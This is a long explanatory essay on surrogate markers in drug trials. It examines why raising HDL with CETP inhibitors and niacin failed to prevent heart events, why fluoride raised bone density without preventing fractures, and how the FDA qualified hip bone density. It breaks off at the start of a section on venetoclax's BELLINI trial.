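### Torcetrapib: more deaths despite better HDL and LDL

ILLUMINATE enrolled patients at high cardiovascular risk in 2004 and 2005. All of them took the statin atorvastatin, and half also took torcetrapib while the other half took a placebo. In December 2006 the trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial because 93 patients on torcetrapib had died, 58% more than the 59 on placebo. Deaths from cardiovascular disease and from other causes were both higher in the torcetrapib group.

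Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) by about 5 mm Hg. It also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium, and patients' potassium levels fell. Drugs that counteract this hormone system prevent heart attacks and deaths, so a drug that stimulates it might be expected to cause them. Chang and colleagues attribute most of the excess deaths to this effect.

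Evidence from rats and people suggests that the harm came from the torcetrapib molecule rather than from blocking CETP. Sviridov (2014), in *High-Density Lipoprotein*, cites an experiment in which torcetrapib raised blood pressure in rats, which do not have CETP. In people, the other three CETP inhibitors had little or no effect on blood pressure, and their large trials did not reproduce the excess deaths. A preliminary safety study of anacetrapib included 1,623 patients, enough to exclude a 25% increase in cardiovascular events like the one seen with torcetrapib.

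This comparison was not possible for milrinone or the arrhythmia drugs, because researchers had no related drugs that changed the marker in the same way without the suspected side effect. An off-target effect is therefore a better-supported explanation for torcetrapib than for the earlier cases. It is still incomplete. Researchers proposed the role of aldosterone after seeing the deaths, and higher blood pressure does not obviously explain the additional non-cardiovascular deaths.

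Sviridov rejects the explanation that side effects account for the trial's result. He argues that they would have had to cancel an expected 25% reduction in risk from lower LDL and a 75% reduction from higher HDL, and also cause the 25% increase seen in the trial. He adds the three to get 125%, which he considers implausible. Relative risks multiply rather than add, but the correct calculation strengthens his case, because the side effects would have had to multiply risk by almost seven (1.25 ÷ (0.75 × 0.25)).

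This is a good argument against the idea that torcetrapib's side effects hid a large benefit from higher HDL, but not against the idea that they caused the extra events. If raising HDL does nothing, the side effects only had to outweigh the benefit of lower LDL, which on Sviridov's figures would require multiplying the risk by about 1.7. On the statin estimate, the required harm is smaller still. If patients began with an LDL of 80 mg/dl, a 25% reduction would be 20 mg/dl, which should prevent about 12% of events, and perhaps half that in the first year of treatment.

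Torcetrapib also lowered LDL, which statin trials had established as a marker for drugs that lower it in other ways. A reviewer who dismissed HDL and relied only on LDL would still have predicted a modest benefit. But evidence that lowering LDL helps patients could not rule out other effects of a particular drug, and torcetrapib raised blood pressure, another well-supported marker.

Smaller trials of torcetrapib used ultrasound to measure plaque or the thickness of artery walls. In two trials of the carotid arteries in the neck, with 900 and 752 patients, the drug did not slow thickening overall, and in the first trial one segment thickened more on torcetrapib. A third trial, in 1,188 patients, found no benefit on its main measure of plaque in the coronary arteries. The imaging results predicted the lack of clinical benefit better than the blood tests did, but the carotid trials ran at the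 same time as ILLUMINATE, and their results came out only after it had ended.

### Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib: no harm, no benefit

Dalcetrapib, a weak CETP inhibitor, raised HDL by about 25% and had no effect on LDL, so its trial is the clearest test of whether raising HDL alone helps. Researchers enrolled patients within 12 weeks of a heart attack or an episode of unstable chest pain. After a median of 31 months, 8.3% of patients on dalcetrapib and 8.0% of those on placebo had had an event counted in the main outcome. The trial ended early because a benefit had become very unlikely.

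If the patients began with an HDL of 40 mg/dl, a 25% increase would add 10 mg/dl. That should reduce events by about 18% to 26% if the population association were causal, but the trial's confidence interval excludes a reduction larger than 7%. Dalcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 0.6 mm Hg and increased C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, though these small changes are unlikely to have hidden a benefit of that size.

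A later analysis of the trial suggested that dalcetrapib had helped patients with one version of the *ADCY9* gene. Armitage and colleagues called the analysis speculative because researchers had performed it after the trial ended and could not explain how the gene would change the drug's effect. The dal-GenE trial later enrolled only people with that version and did not find a statistically significant reduction in cardiovascular events.

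Evacetrapib, a much stronger drug, more than doubled HDL without raising blood pressure, but 12.9% of patients taking it had an event counted in the main outcome, compared with 12.8% on placebo. Its trial also ended early, after a median follow-up of just over two years.

Evacetrapib also seemed to reduce LDL by 37%, which should have helped by itself. Armitage and colleagues think the real reduction was closer to 19%, because apolipoprotein B (apoB) fell by only that much. Each LDL and VLDL particle carries one molecule of apoB, so apoB measures the number of particles that can enter artery walls, whereas LDL cholesterol measures how much cholesterol the LDL particles carry. CETP inhibitors reduce that cholesterol more than they reduce the number of particles.

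Using the smaller figure, Armitage and colleagues would have expected about 9% fewer events during the trial. The confidence interval narrowly excludes a reduction that large, so the evacetrapib result is slightly hard to explain if CETP inhibitors work by lowering LDL, and much harder to explain if they work by raising HDL.

The drugs also interfered with the measurement of LDL. Many laboratories do not measure it directly but estimate it with the Friedewald formula, in mg/dl:

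LDL cholesterol = total cholesterol − HDL cholesterol − triglycerides ÷ 5.

The last term, triglycerides divided by five, estimates the cholesterol in VLDL, and is accurate only if VLDL contains triglycerides and cholesterol in the usual ratio. That ratio is reliable enough in untreated patients, but CETP inhibitors change it by stopping the exchange that moves cholesterol into VLDL and triglycerides out. For a hypothetical patient with triglycerides of 120 mg/dl, the formula subtracts 24 for VLDL cholesterol. If the drug has reduced the true amount to 14, the formula underestimates the patient's LDL cholesterol by 10 mg/dl.

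### Niacin

Niacin, or vitamin B3, raises HDL through a different mechanism than CETP inhibitors, so it helps test whether the problem lay with those drugs. D'Andrea, Hey and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessment of the Role of Niacin in Managing Cardiovascular Disease Outcomes* that prescriptions for the slow-release form grew by almost 200% between 2002 and 2009, to almost 700,000 a month. Of the 119 niacin trials they reviewed, 102 measured only markers.

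Two large trials then tested whether adding niacin to a statin prevented cardiovascular events. AIM-HIGH gave 3,414 patients with coronary disease and low HDL either 1.5 to 2 grams of niacin a day or placebo, and followed them for about three years. *Niacin in Patients with Low HDL Cholesterol Levels Receiving Intensive Statin Therapy* (Boden, Probstfield and colleagues, 2011) reported that 16.4% of patients on niacin and 16.2% on placebo had a cardiovascular event. HDL differed by only about 4 mg/dl between the groups. A difference that small predicts an 8% to 11% reduction in events, which the trial was too small to rule out.

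HPS2-THRIVE was much larger, with 25,673 patients in Britain, Scandinavia and China. The treatment group took 2 grams of niacin a day with laropiprant, a drug that reduces the flushing niacin causes. *Effects of Extended-Release Niacin with Laropiprant in High-Risk Patients* (HPS2-THRIVE Collaborative Group, 2014) reported that after almost four years, 13.2% of the treatment group and 13.7% of the placebo group had had a major vascular event. The treatment raised HDL by about 6 mg/dl and lowered LDL by about 10 mg/dl. If both markers caused changes in risk, events should have fallen by roughly 16% to 22%. The observed reduction was 4%, with a confidence interval from a 10% reduction to a 3% increase. Patients on niacin also had more diabetes, bleeding and infections. HPS2-THRIVE's result is harder to dismiss than AIM-HIGH's, although laropiprant may have had effects of its own.

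In 2016 the FDA withdrew its approval of niacin for use with statins. D'Andrea and colleagues did find fewer heart problems and strokes in patients who took niacin without a statin, mainly because of two trials from the 1970s and 1980s. Niacin also lowers LDL and triglycerides, so those trials do not show that raising HDL caused the benefit. Niacin might instead have helped because the patients' LDL had not yet been treated.

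Across 14 trials, D'Andrea and colleagues found no relation between how much niacin raised HDL and how much it reduced risk, but one would be hard to detect with so few trials. Their confidence interval for all cardiovascular events includes a reduction of about 1% for each 1% increase in HDL, roughly what the population studies predict. The individual large trials are stronger evidence against HDL than this comparison.

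### Mendelian randomization

A drug trial cannot completely separate the effect of a marker from the other effects of the drug that changes it. Genetic studies offer another way to test the marker's effect, because some people inherit gene variants that raise their HDL cholesterol throughout life without taking any drug. Researchers call this method Mendelian randomization.

1. Find a gene variant that raises HDL and, as far as possible, changes no other risk factor.
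2. Measure how much higher HDL is in people who carry the variant.
3. Use the population association between HDL and heart attacks to calculate how much lower their risk should be if HDL were the cause.
4. Compare the heart attacks that carriers and non-carriers actually have.

The method relies on the fact that a parent with one copy of a variant passes it to each child by chance, much as a trial randomly assigns patients to a drug. Diet, income and later heart disease do not change which variant a person inherited. In the causal diagram used for milrinone, the variant takes the place of the treatment. If its only path to the outcome runs through the marker, any difference in heart attacks between carriers and non-carriers must come from the marker.

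Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012) tested whether higher HDL prevents heart attacks in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*. They studied a variant in the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down fats in HDL. About 2.6% of people carried the variant. Carriers had HDL about 5.5 mg/dl higher than non-carriers, but similar LDL and other risk factors. If HDL protected people as much as the population association suggested, carriers should have had 13% lower odds of a heart attack. Across 20 studies with 20,913 heart attack patients and 95,407 other people, their odds were 1% lower (95% confidence interval 12% lower to 11% higher).

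The interval only just excludes the prediction, so the researchers ran a second test using a score that combined 14 common variants that affect HDL. In population data, an increase of one standard deviation in HDL went with 38% lower odds of a heart attack. For the same increase due to genes, the odds were 7% lower, and the interval ran from 32% lower to 26% higher. They then did the same for LDL as a check on the method. An increase of one standard deviation in LDL went with 54% higher odds in the population data and 113% higher odds in the genetic data. The method therefore detected the causal effect of LDL that trials had already confirmed. The genetic effect may be larger because the variants act over a whole lifetime.

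Studies of the CETP gene itself are harder to interpret, because in Europeans its variants usually raise HDL and lower LDL together. Armitage and colleagues describe a study of 58,469 people, 60 of whom carried variants that disable one copy of the gene. Those 60 had HDL about 23 mg/dl higher and LDL about 12 mg/dl lower than non-carriers. Carriers had 30% lower odds of coronary disease, which either the higher HDL or the lower LDL could explain.

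A study of more than 150,000 people in China tested genetic variants that raised HDL but did not lower LDL. Carriers had almost the same rate of major vascular events as other people (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.04). The dalcetrapib trial, which tested a drug with a similar effect on cholesterol, had the same result.

Mendelian randomization has its own weaknesses. A genetic variant may affect the outcome by an unidentified route, like a drug's off-target effect. A variant also changes a marker for life, while a drug may change it only from age 65, so the effects may differ.

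Genetic studies strongly support lipoprotein(a), an LDL-like particle, as a cause of heart disease, but lowering it did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events in a trial that Campbell describes. The trial, Lp(a)HORIZON, tested the drug pelacarsen in 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease and high lipoprotein(a). Ray told Campbell that he still thinks the particle is a cause, and suggested that treatment may come too late for patients who already have disease and whose other risk factors are under control.

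Trials and genetic studies both failed to find the predicted benefit of higher HDL cholesterol. The two methods have different weaknesses, so the HDL case does not depend on genetic evidence alone.

### Why anacetrapib helped a little

Anacetrapib is the only CETP inhibitor that reduced cardiovascular events in a large trial. In REVEAL, more than 30,000 patients with vascular disease who were already on intensive statin treatment received the drug or a placebo. Over about four years, major coronary events were 9% less common with anacetrapib than with placebo. The drug did not significantly reduce overall or cardiovascular deaths.

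HDL doubled, but the benefit is far too small to credit to that increase. For a doubling from 40 mg/dl, for example, the population association predicts 55% to 70% fewer events.

The reduction in non-HDL cholesterol, which is total cholesterol minus HDL, fits the trial's result much better. Non-HDL cholesterol includes the cholesterol in LDL, VLDL and similar particles, and calculating it requires no assumption about the ratio in VLDL. Anacetrapib lowered it by 17 mg/dl. At the statin estimate of 22% for each 39 mg/dl, the predicted reduction is about 10%, close to the 9% that the trial found. Nurmohamed and colleagues plot the same comparison, and REVEAL's result falls in line with those of the statin trials.

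Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. Ference and colleagues used data from 102,837 people to compare variants in the CETP gene with variants in the genes that statins and other LDL-lowering drugs target. For the same difference in apoB, all the variants reduced cardiovascular risk by about the same amount. Among people who had also inherited variants that mimic a statin, the CETP variants reduced apoB less than they reduced LDL cholesterol, and the benefit was smaller. Armitage and colleagues add that CETP variants with no effect on apoB have no effect on cardiovascular risk.

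Lower non-HDL cholesterol accounts for the whole 9% reduction in REVEAL, and the dalcetrapib trial gives no reason to attribute any of it to HDL. HDL could still have made a small contribution, because the confidence interval runs from 3% to 15%.

Some of the benefit may have come later. Nurmohamed and colleagues, two of whom have ties to a company developing a rival CETP inhibitor, cite longer follow-up of REVEAL in which major events fell by 20%. Merck, the manufacturer, still did not seek approval. The benefit was small, and the drug accumulates in body fat; in one study, it was still detectable in the blood two to four years after the last dose.

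### HDL's function rather than its amount

Defenders of HDL reply that the drugs raised it in the wrong way. Sviridov compares reverse cholesterol transport to a flow, in which HDL is an intermediate stage. HDL can rise because cells are passing more cholesterol into the system or because cholesterol is leaving the blood more slowly. A blood test shows the same high level in both cases.

CETP inhibitors raise HDL by blocking a route through which cholesterol leaves it. Sviridov estimates that in humans this route, from HDL to LDL through CETP, carries almost 90% of the cholesterol returning to the liver. Several studies of the CETP inhibitor torcetrapib found no increase in cholesterol excretion. He puts niacin and the endothelial lipase variant in the same category. On this account, high HDL in healthy people is a sign of fast cholesterol flow, and the drugs and the variant raised HDL without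 speeding up that flow.

The best evidence that a higher HDL level doesn't necessarily mean better HDL function comes from P376L, a rare variant in the gene for the receptor through which the liver takes up cholesterol from HDL. When the receptor works poorly, cholesterol stays in the blood and HDL rises. Giammanco and colleagues report that carriers of the variant have a 79% higher risk of coronary disease. HDL can therefore rise when the process thought to make it protective fails.

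If this is right, a drug should supply new HDL particles instead of delaying the removal of old ones. Sviridov cited small trials of infused HDL as encouraging. A decade later, Gibson, Duffy and colleagues (2024) reported a large trial, AEGIS-II, in *Apolipoprotein A1 Infusions and Cardiovascular Outcomes after Acute Myocardial Infarction*. They gave 18,219 patients who had just had a heart attack four weekly infusions of either a placebo or CSL112, a drug containing apolipoprotein A-I, the main protein of HDL, purified from human plasma. In earlier studies, CSL112 had greatly increased the blood's ability to draw cholesterol out of cells in a laboratory test, which is the function that defenders of HDL consider important.

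Within 90 days, 4.8% of patients on CSL112 had died of cardiovascular disease or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 5.2% on placebo. This was a 7% relative reduction, but the confidence interval ran from a 19% reduction to a 5% increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The differences at six months and a year were similar in size and also not statistically significant.

AEGIS-II rules out a large benefit from this treatment, but not a small one. Four infusions may also be too few. Even statins have only about half of their full effect in the first year, according to Armitage and colleagues, so longer treatment might work better. Meanwhile, defenders of these drugs have moved from HDL cholesterol to the ability to draw out cholesterol, which is also a surrogate for fewer heart attacks and predicted a larger benefit than the trial found.

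Another possibility, which Kaur and colleagues mention, is that CETP inhibitors make HDL particles that work poorly. But Sviridov cites studies in animals and people in which the drugs did not impair HDL's ability to take up cholesterol or reduce inflammation.

### Obicetrapib and the trial still to report

The newest CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, is being developed to lower LDL. In an early trial of 120 patients already taking high-dose statins, 10 mg a day reduced LDL by 51% by the reference method and apoB by about 30%. HDL rose by 165%, but the developers no longer expect the drug's benefit to come from that increase.

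In September 2026 the European Commission approved obicetrapib, the first approval of any CETP inhibitor. The developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), says the decision rested on its clinical program, including trials in which the drug lowered LDL by up to 40%. secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing, reports that the approval requires the company to carry out a further efficacy study that includes the final results of its outcome trial, PREVAIL.

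As of November 4, 2026, PREVAIL's results were not yet available. The trial has enrolled more than 9,500 patients with artery disease whose LDL remains too high despite treatment. NewAmsterdam Pharma expects the result of an interim analysis in the first quarter of 2027. According to MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*, the trial will continue to the end of 2027 unless it is stopped early after that analysis.

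MarketBeat also reports that the company has changed the trial's main outcome. It originally counted cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and urgent procedures to reopen or bypass arteries. It now counts non-urgent procedures too. This adds events and makes a real effect easier to detect, but doctors decide when to perform many of these procedures, and patients would care more about the deaths and heart attacks. The interim analysis also requires a positive result on a narrower outcome that excludes the procedures, which reduces the concern.

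Company executives cite an earlier trial, BROADWAY, in which patients on obicetrapib had 21% fewer cardiovascular events over a year. BROADWAY's main purpose was to measure LDL, and a year is a short time to count events, so PREVAIL will be much better evidence.

A positive result would not validate HDL as a surrogate, because obicetrapib also lowers LDL, apoB and lipoprotein(a). Researchers would need to compare the benefit with the one expected from the reduction in apoB. A much larger benefit would be a reason to reconsider HDL, although the drug's other effects could also explain it. The trial may also reveal harms that lipid tests would miss. Chang and colleagues cite a Danish study in which people with genetically low CETP had a higher risk of age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. If low CETP causes the disease, blocking the protein would raise the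 risk even with a drug that had no off-target effects.

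## Fluoride and bone density

No trial of an HDL drug clearly showed that raising HDL helped patients. Bone density has a much better record, because many drugs that raise it also prevent fractures. But a 1990 trial of sodium fluoride reported that the drug greatly increased bone density without reducing spine fractures, and that patients taking it had three times as many fractures elsewhere as the control group.

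### What a bone scan measures

Osteoporosis is bone loss that makes the skeleton easy to break, and it is most common in women after menopause. Doctors diagnose it with dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a scan that uses X-rays at two energies to tell bone from soft tissue. The scan measures bone mineral density, the amount of mineral per square centimeter of the image. Doctors usually convert this to a T-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for young adults. A T-score of −2.5 or lower means osteoporosis.

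Bone density predicts fractures well. *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update 1* (2016), which the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health filed with the FDA in support of the marker, cites a study of 9,704 American women. Hip fractures were about ten times as common in the quarter of women with the lowest hip density as in the quarter with the highest, and each standard deviation decrease in density was associated with 2.6 times the risk.

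Bone density also has a physical basis as a marker. When researchers load bones until they break, density accounts for 60% to 70% of the differences in strength. The rest depends on properties the scan does not measure, such as how well the struts inside the bone connect and how sound the material is.

### The 1990 trial

At the time, fluoride was the only agent known to make the body form new bone. The standard drugs, estrogen and calcitonin, mainly slowed further loss. Lindsay (1990) wrote in *Fluoride and Bone*, an editorial published alongside the trial, that almost no well-controlled studies had counted fractures in women taking fluoride. The National Institutes of Health had asked researchers to propose such studies in the early 1980s.

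Lawrence Riggs and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic ran one of the resulting trials. They recruited 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who already had fractured vertebrae, and randomly assigned them to 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo for four years. Both groups took calcium. Compared with placebo, fluoride raised density by 35% in the lower spine, 12% in the neck of the thigh bone and 10% in another part of the hip. Density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone.

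| Over four years | Fluoride (101 women) | Placebo (101 women) |
|---|---|---|
| New vertebral fractures | 163 | 136 |
| New non-vertebral fractures | 72 | 24 |
| Hip fractures, complete or incomplete | 6 | 1 |
| Women whose side effects required a lower dose | 54 | 24 |

The difference in vertebral fractures could easily be due to chance, but the difference in non-vertebral fractures is unlikely to be. *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water*, a European safety review, gives a relative risk of 3.2 for non-vertebral fractures (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.6).

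The true increase in fractures may be somewhat smaller. Most of the additional fractures were incomplete, meaning the bone had cracked without breaking through. Fluoride also caused leg pain, and 11 of the 19 women with leg pain had an incomplete fracture at the painful spot. Pain gives doctors a reason to take an X-ray, so they may have missed more of these cracks in the placebo group. Complete fractures are harder to miss, and Lindsay reports that they were twice as common on fluoride.

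Other trials had similar results for the spine. Michael Kleerekoper and colleagues at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit tested the same dose in a trial of 84 women and found no significant difference in vertebral fractures. In *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000) pooled the controlled trials and concluded that fluoride raises spinal density without reducing vertebral fractures, and that higher doses cause more fractures elsewhere. A systematic review published by Cochrane reached the same conclusion.

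### Why denser bone was weaker

Bone mineral is mostly hydroxyapatite, a crystal made of calcium, phosphate and hydroxyl groups (an oxygen atom joined to a hydrogen atom). Fluoride replaces the hydroxyl groups and turns the crystal into fluorapatite. *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes the resulting tissue as denser but more brittle. Lindsay adds that the new bone can be disorganized, more like the bone of an immature skeleton than the layered bone of an adult. The Detroit researchers took bone samples and found mineralization defects in 17% of the women on fluoride and in none of the controls.

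A simplified calculation shows how the scan could mislead. Suppose a bone's strength is its density multiplied by the quality of its material. If density rises by 35% and quality falls by 26%, strength barely changes, because 1.35 × 0.74 is about 1, but the scan shows only the increase in density.

Bone density after fluoride treatment could be within the normal range. If young adults average 100 with a standard deviation of 10 (invented numbers, for illustration), a woman with a T-score of −2.5 has a density of 75, and a 35% gain brings her to 101, which is normal for a young woman. In the general population, people with that density have few fractures. But fluoride had changed the bone material, so the old relation between density and fracture risk no longer held.

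Material quality is only part of the explanation. Fluoride built up the spongy bone that fills the vertebrae, but the dense outer bone that forms the shafts of the limbs lost mineral, as the fall in density at the radius showed. The limbs may therefore have lost both density and quality, which fits the rise in non-vertebral fractures. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, Joseph Melton, one of the trial's investigators, concluded that bones had become more fragile overall even though bone mass had risen.

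### Did the problem extend to every drug?

Lindsay concluded that a gain in bone density on fluoride, whatever the dose or preparation, cannot stand in for a reduction in fractures. Lindsay also asked whether any treatment that adds bone could restore strength in women with established osteoporosis, because some of the struts inside their bones have already broken and thickening the remaining ones does not reconnect them. If none could, density would be a poor target in these women even with a drug that makes normal bone.

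The wider doubt influenced policy. Etidronate is a bisphosphonate, a type of drug that slows the cells that break down bone. In 1991 a trial of it appeared to show more fractures in one subgroup in the third year. According to IFP's essay, the apparent increase was probably chance, and people took it seriously only because of fluoride. From the mid-1990s the FDA approved osteoporosis drugs on the basis of large trials that counted fractures.

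Those trials answered Lindsay's question. According to the FNIH filing, the later bisphosphonates reduced hip fractures by 40% to 50% and all non-vertebral fractures by 20% to 25%, including in women who had already broken a vertebra. Drugs that act differently also reduced fractures. Denosumab blocks a signal that bone-removing cells need, while teriparatide stimulates new bone formation. Because the trials also measured density, researchers could later check whether larger density gains went with fewer fractures.

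### The SABRE project

The Study to Advance BMD as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE) began in 2013 to make that check. Its researchers persuaded about 15 companies to share individual patient records and collected data from 52 trials with 160,000 people, according to the University of California, San Francisco, which holds the data.

Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, used the 22 placebo-controlled trials with suitable data, which had 122,235 participants. They plotted each trial's gain in hip density against its reduction in fractures and fitted a line. The r² value in the table is the share of the variation in fracture reduction between trials that the density gain accounts for. The last column gives the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain over placebo that predicts a real reduction in fractures in a new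 trial.

| Fracture type | r² for density gain at 24 months (95% interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebral | 0.73 (0.33–0.84) | 1.43% |
| Non-vertebral | 0.53 (0.11–0.72) | 2.13% |
| Hip | 0.41 (0.02–0.65) | 3.07% |
| All that caused symptoms | 0.71 (0.32–0.83) | 2.04% |

Researchers often treat an r² of 0.65 as the mark of a strong surrogate. Bone density exceeds that for vertebral fractures and for symptomatic fractures as a group, but falls well short for hip fractures, the most dangerous kind. Hip fractures are rare, with only 837 in the 14 trials of the 24-month analysis, so the low figure may reflect noise as much as a weak relation. Regulators accept blood pressure as a surrogate, though IFP's essay gives an r² of only 0.58 for diastolic blood pressure and stroke.

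Larger gains in bone density were also associated with larger reductions in fractures. In an earlier SABRE analysis of 23 trials, described in Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021), the drug with the smallest effect on hip density reduced vertebral fractures by 23%, and the drug with the largest effect reduced them by 66%.

None of the 22 trials tested fluoride. They tested bisphosphonates, estrogen, denosumab, drugs that act on estrogen receptors, teriparatide and its relatives, romosozumab and odanacatib. The researchers included only trials for which they had individual records of both density and fractures. The omission matters because fluoride would have looked excellent by SABRE's standard. Its 12% gain at the neck of the thigh bone over four years is about four times the threshold for hip fractures, although that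 threshold is for the whole hip over two years. The Mayo trial was small and would have had little weight in the analysis, but its density gain was so far from the others that it could still have flattened the line relating density to fractures.

SABRE therefore measured how well density predicts fractures among drugs that leave bone quality largely intact. In *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether it would also predict them for a new kind of drug. They compared the results for all drugs with those for antiresorptives, which mainly slow bone loss. For vertebral fractures, the r² was 0.73 with all drugs and 0.78 with antiresorptives alone, and they concluded that density predicts fractures regardless of how a drug works.

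The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, because 12 of the 14 trials in the first figure are also in the second, so the two were bound to be similar. The researchers acknowledged that they had too few other trials to analyze separately. The individual trials are more useful evidence. Teriparatide and odanacatib, which work in unusual ways, both fell on the line at 24 months. In the 12-month analysis, teriparatide and two related drugs prevented more vertebral fractures than their density gains predicted, although the estimates were imprecise. If that difference is real, the same gain in density prevents more vertebral fractures with these drugs than with bisphosphonates. With high-dose fluoride, the gain in density did not prevent fractures.

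### What the FDA accepted

On December 19, 2025, the FDA qualified hip density as a validated surrogate endpoint, and a 2026 review, *Imminent fracture risk*, describes that decision as current. It was the first surrogate endpoint to pass through the agency's Biomarker Qualification Program, according to an announcement on Business Wire. Before this, a company had to negotiate the use of density for its own drug. Now any company can use it within the stated context of use without that negotiation.

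That context, as FDA (2025) describes it, covers the percentage change in total hip density after 24 months, measured by DXA, in late-stage trials of drugs for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. It does not cover men, spinal density or decisions about individual patients. SABRE's evidence came from people who had not taken osteoporosis drugs before, so it is weaker for women switching from one drug to another.

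SABRE had proposed a narrower context. The FNIH filing would have required a minimum gain in bone density, for example 3%. It would also have required animal studies showing that the drug produced bone of normal or better quality and kept the usual relation between density and strength, and a randomized trial showing fewer vertebral fractures. Fluoride would have failed the fracture requirement, whatever the animal studies showed. The FDA's announcement does not mention a minimum gain, a class of drugs or a trial of vertebral fractures, but the agency's separate guidance, *Osteoporosis* (2019), recommends animal studies of bone quality to support any approval.

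Accepting bone density as a surrogate only for listed drug classes would have been simpler and would have excluded fluoride. It would also have excluded most drugs worth developing, since new drugs tend to work in new ways. Requiring normal bone quality instead is based on the property that fluoride-treated bone lacked, so it can also apply to future drugs. On this view, density is a valid surrogate for treatments that add bone of normal quality.

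Fluoride's effects may depend on the dose. Kanis, Mallette and colleagues objected in *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis*, a letter about the Mayo trial, that the trial's design might have exaggerated the risks and hidden benefits. *Sustained-release sodium fluoride in the management of established postmenopausal osteoporosis* reports that a slow-release form, which kept fluoride in the blood below toxic levels, prevented 70% to 80% of spinal fractures with no increase in hip fractures. *The Role of Trace Elements and Minerals in Osteoporosis* cites a meta-analysis that found fewer fractures only at low doses. These results conflict with the pooled trials and don't establish that low-dose fluoride works, but they make it plausible that the damage depended on how much fluoride entered the bone.

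### What would have warned the investigators

Riggs and colleagues counted fractures because they already suspected that bone formed under fluoride might be weaker. One reason for concern was that fluoride enters the bone mineral. A study published in 1989 found a surprisingly high rate of hip fractures in treated women, but researchers disagreed about whether fluoride was to blame, and the study came too late to influence the design of Riggs and colleagues' four-year trial, published in March 1990. Their scans of several sites showed that the forearm was losing mineral while the spine gained it, a warning sign that a scan of the spine alone would have missed.

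Breaking animal bones in a laboratory would have given the most direct warning about fluoride. Researchers can remove a rat's ovaries, which causes bone loss much like that after menopause, treat the animal, and then measure its bone density and the force needed to break its bones. If a drug raises density but not strength, density scans are misleading for that drug. Researchers cannot do this test in patients, and Mezher (2016), in *FDA Issues New Guidance on Osteoporosis Drug Development*, reports that the agency asked for long-term animal studies because no reliable scan measures bone quality in people.

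Sundeep Khosla, a bone specialist at the Mayo Clinic, told Healio that with today's animal testing fluoride would never reach a clinical trial. He co-authored a SABRE paper, *Validation of the Surrogate Threshold Effect for Change in Bone Mineral Density* (Eastell, Vittinghoff and colleagues, 2021), so he has an interest in showing that a failure like fluoride's could not recur. Still, his claim is reasonable, since these tests are designed to detect weak bone.

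Trials based on density would not detect harm outside the skeleton. Odanacatib raised density and prevented fractures about as well as its density gain predicted, but Merck abandoned it in 2016 because a five-year trial of 16,000 women showed that it increased the risk of stroke. Richard Eastell, one of SABRE's leaders, told Healio that trials of that size pick up rare side effects. According to IFP's essay, a trial based on density would need only 500 to 1,000 patients. That is too few to detect most rare harms. In its filing, FNIH proposes larger safety studies after approval, when patients outside the trials would already be taking the drug.

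## Venetoclax in myeloma and voxelotor in sickle cell disease

Researchers ran the main trials of venetoclax and voxelotor about 25 years after CAST and PROMISE. Yet in 2019 the FDA reported that venetoclax, a cancer drug, had roughly doubled the risk of death in a myeloma trial while improving three measures of the cancer. In 2024 Pfizer withdrew voxelotor, a sickle cell drug that had received accelerated approval because it raised patients' hemoglobin. The FDA grants this provisional approval based on markers that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

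### Accelerated approval

To qualify, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and meet a need that existing treatments do not. Its manufacturer must show an effect on a marker of this kind, or on an intermediate endpoint that a trial can measure before death or irreversible harm occurs. FDA's draft guidance *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) adds that the agency considers how severe and rare the disease is and whether patients have alternatives, so evidence that is enough for one disease may be too little for another.

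The FDA then generally requires a confirmatory trial. If that trial shows a benefit, the approval becomes traditional, and if it doesn't, the drug may lose its approval. Congress has amended the law to let the agency require that this trial be under way before approval, according to the FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), another draft.

Asianet Newsable's *Replimune's First Commercial Drug Arrives*, a financial news article, cites an analysis of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had converted 63% of the approvals to traditional ones, 22% had been withdrawn, and 15% were still unresolved after more than five years. Conversion does not necessarily mean that a drug lengthened life, because a confirmatory trial may measure something other than survival.

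### The BELLINI trial

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, the white blood cells in the bone marrow that make antibodies. Venetoclax blocks BCL-2, a protein that stops cells from destroying themselves. Some myeloma cells depend on this protein. The FDA had approved venetoclax only for other cancers, and BELLINI was a large trial of the drug in myeloma.

The trial enrolled 291 patients whose myeloma had returned or stopped responding after one to three earlier treatments. Everyone received two standard drugs, bortezomib and dexamethasone. Two thirds also received venetoclax and the rest received a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

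The trial also measured minimal residual disease, the cancer cells that remain in the bone marrow after treatment. Laboratories look for these cells by sequencing DNA or by sorting cells by the proteins they carry. In BELLINI, a patient counted as negative if the test found fewer than about one cancer cell per 100,000 cells. FDA (2019) published these interim results after a median follow-up of about 18 months.

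| | Venetoclax (194 patients) | Placebo (97 patients) |
|---|---|---|
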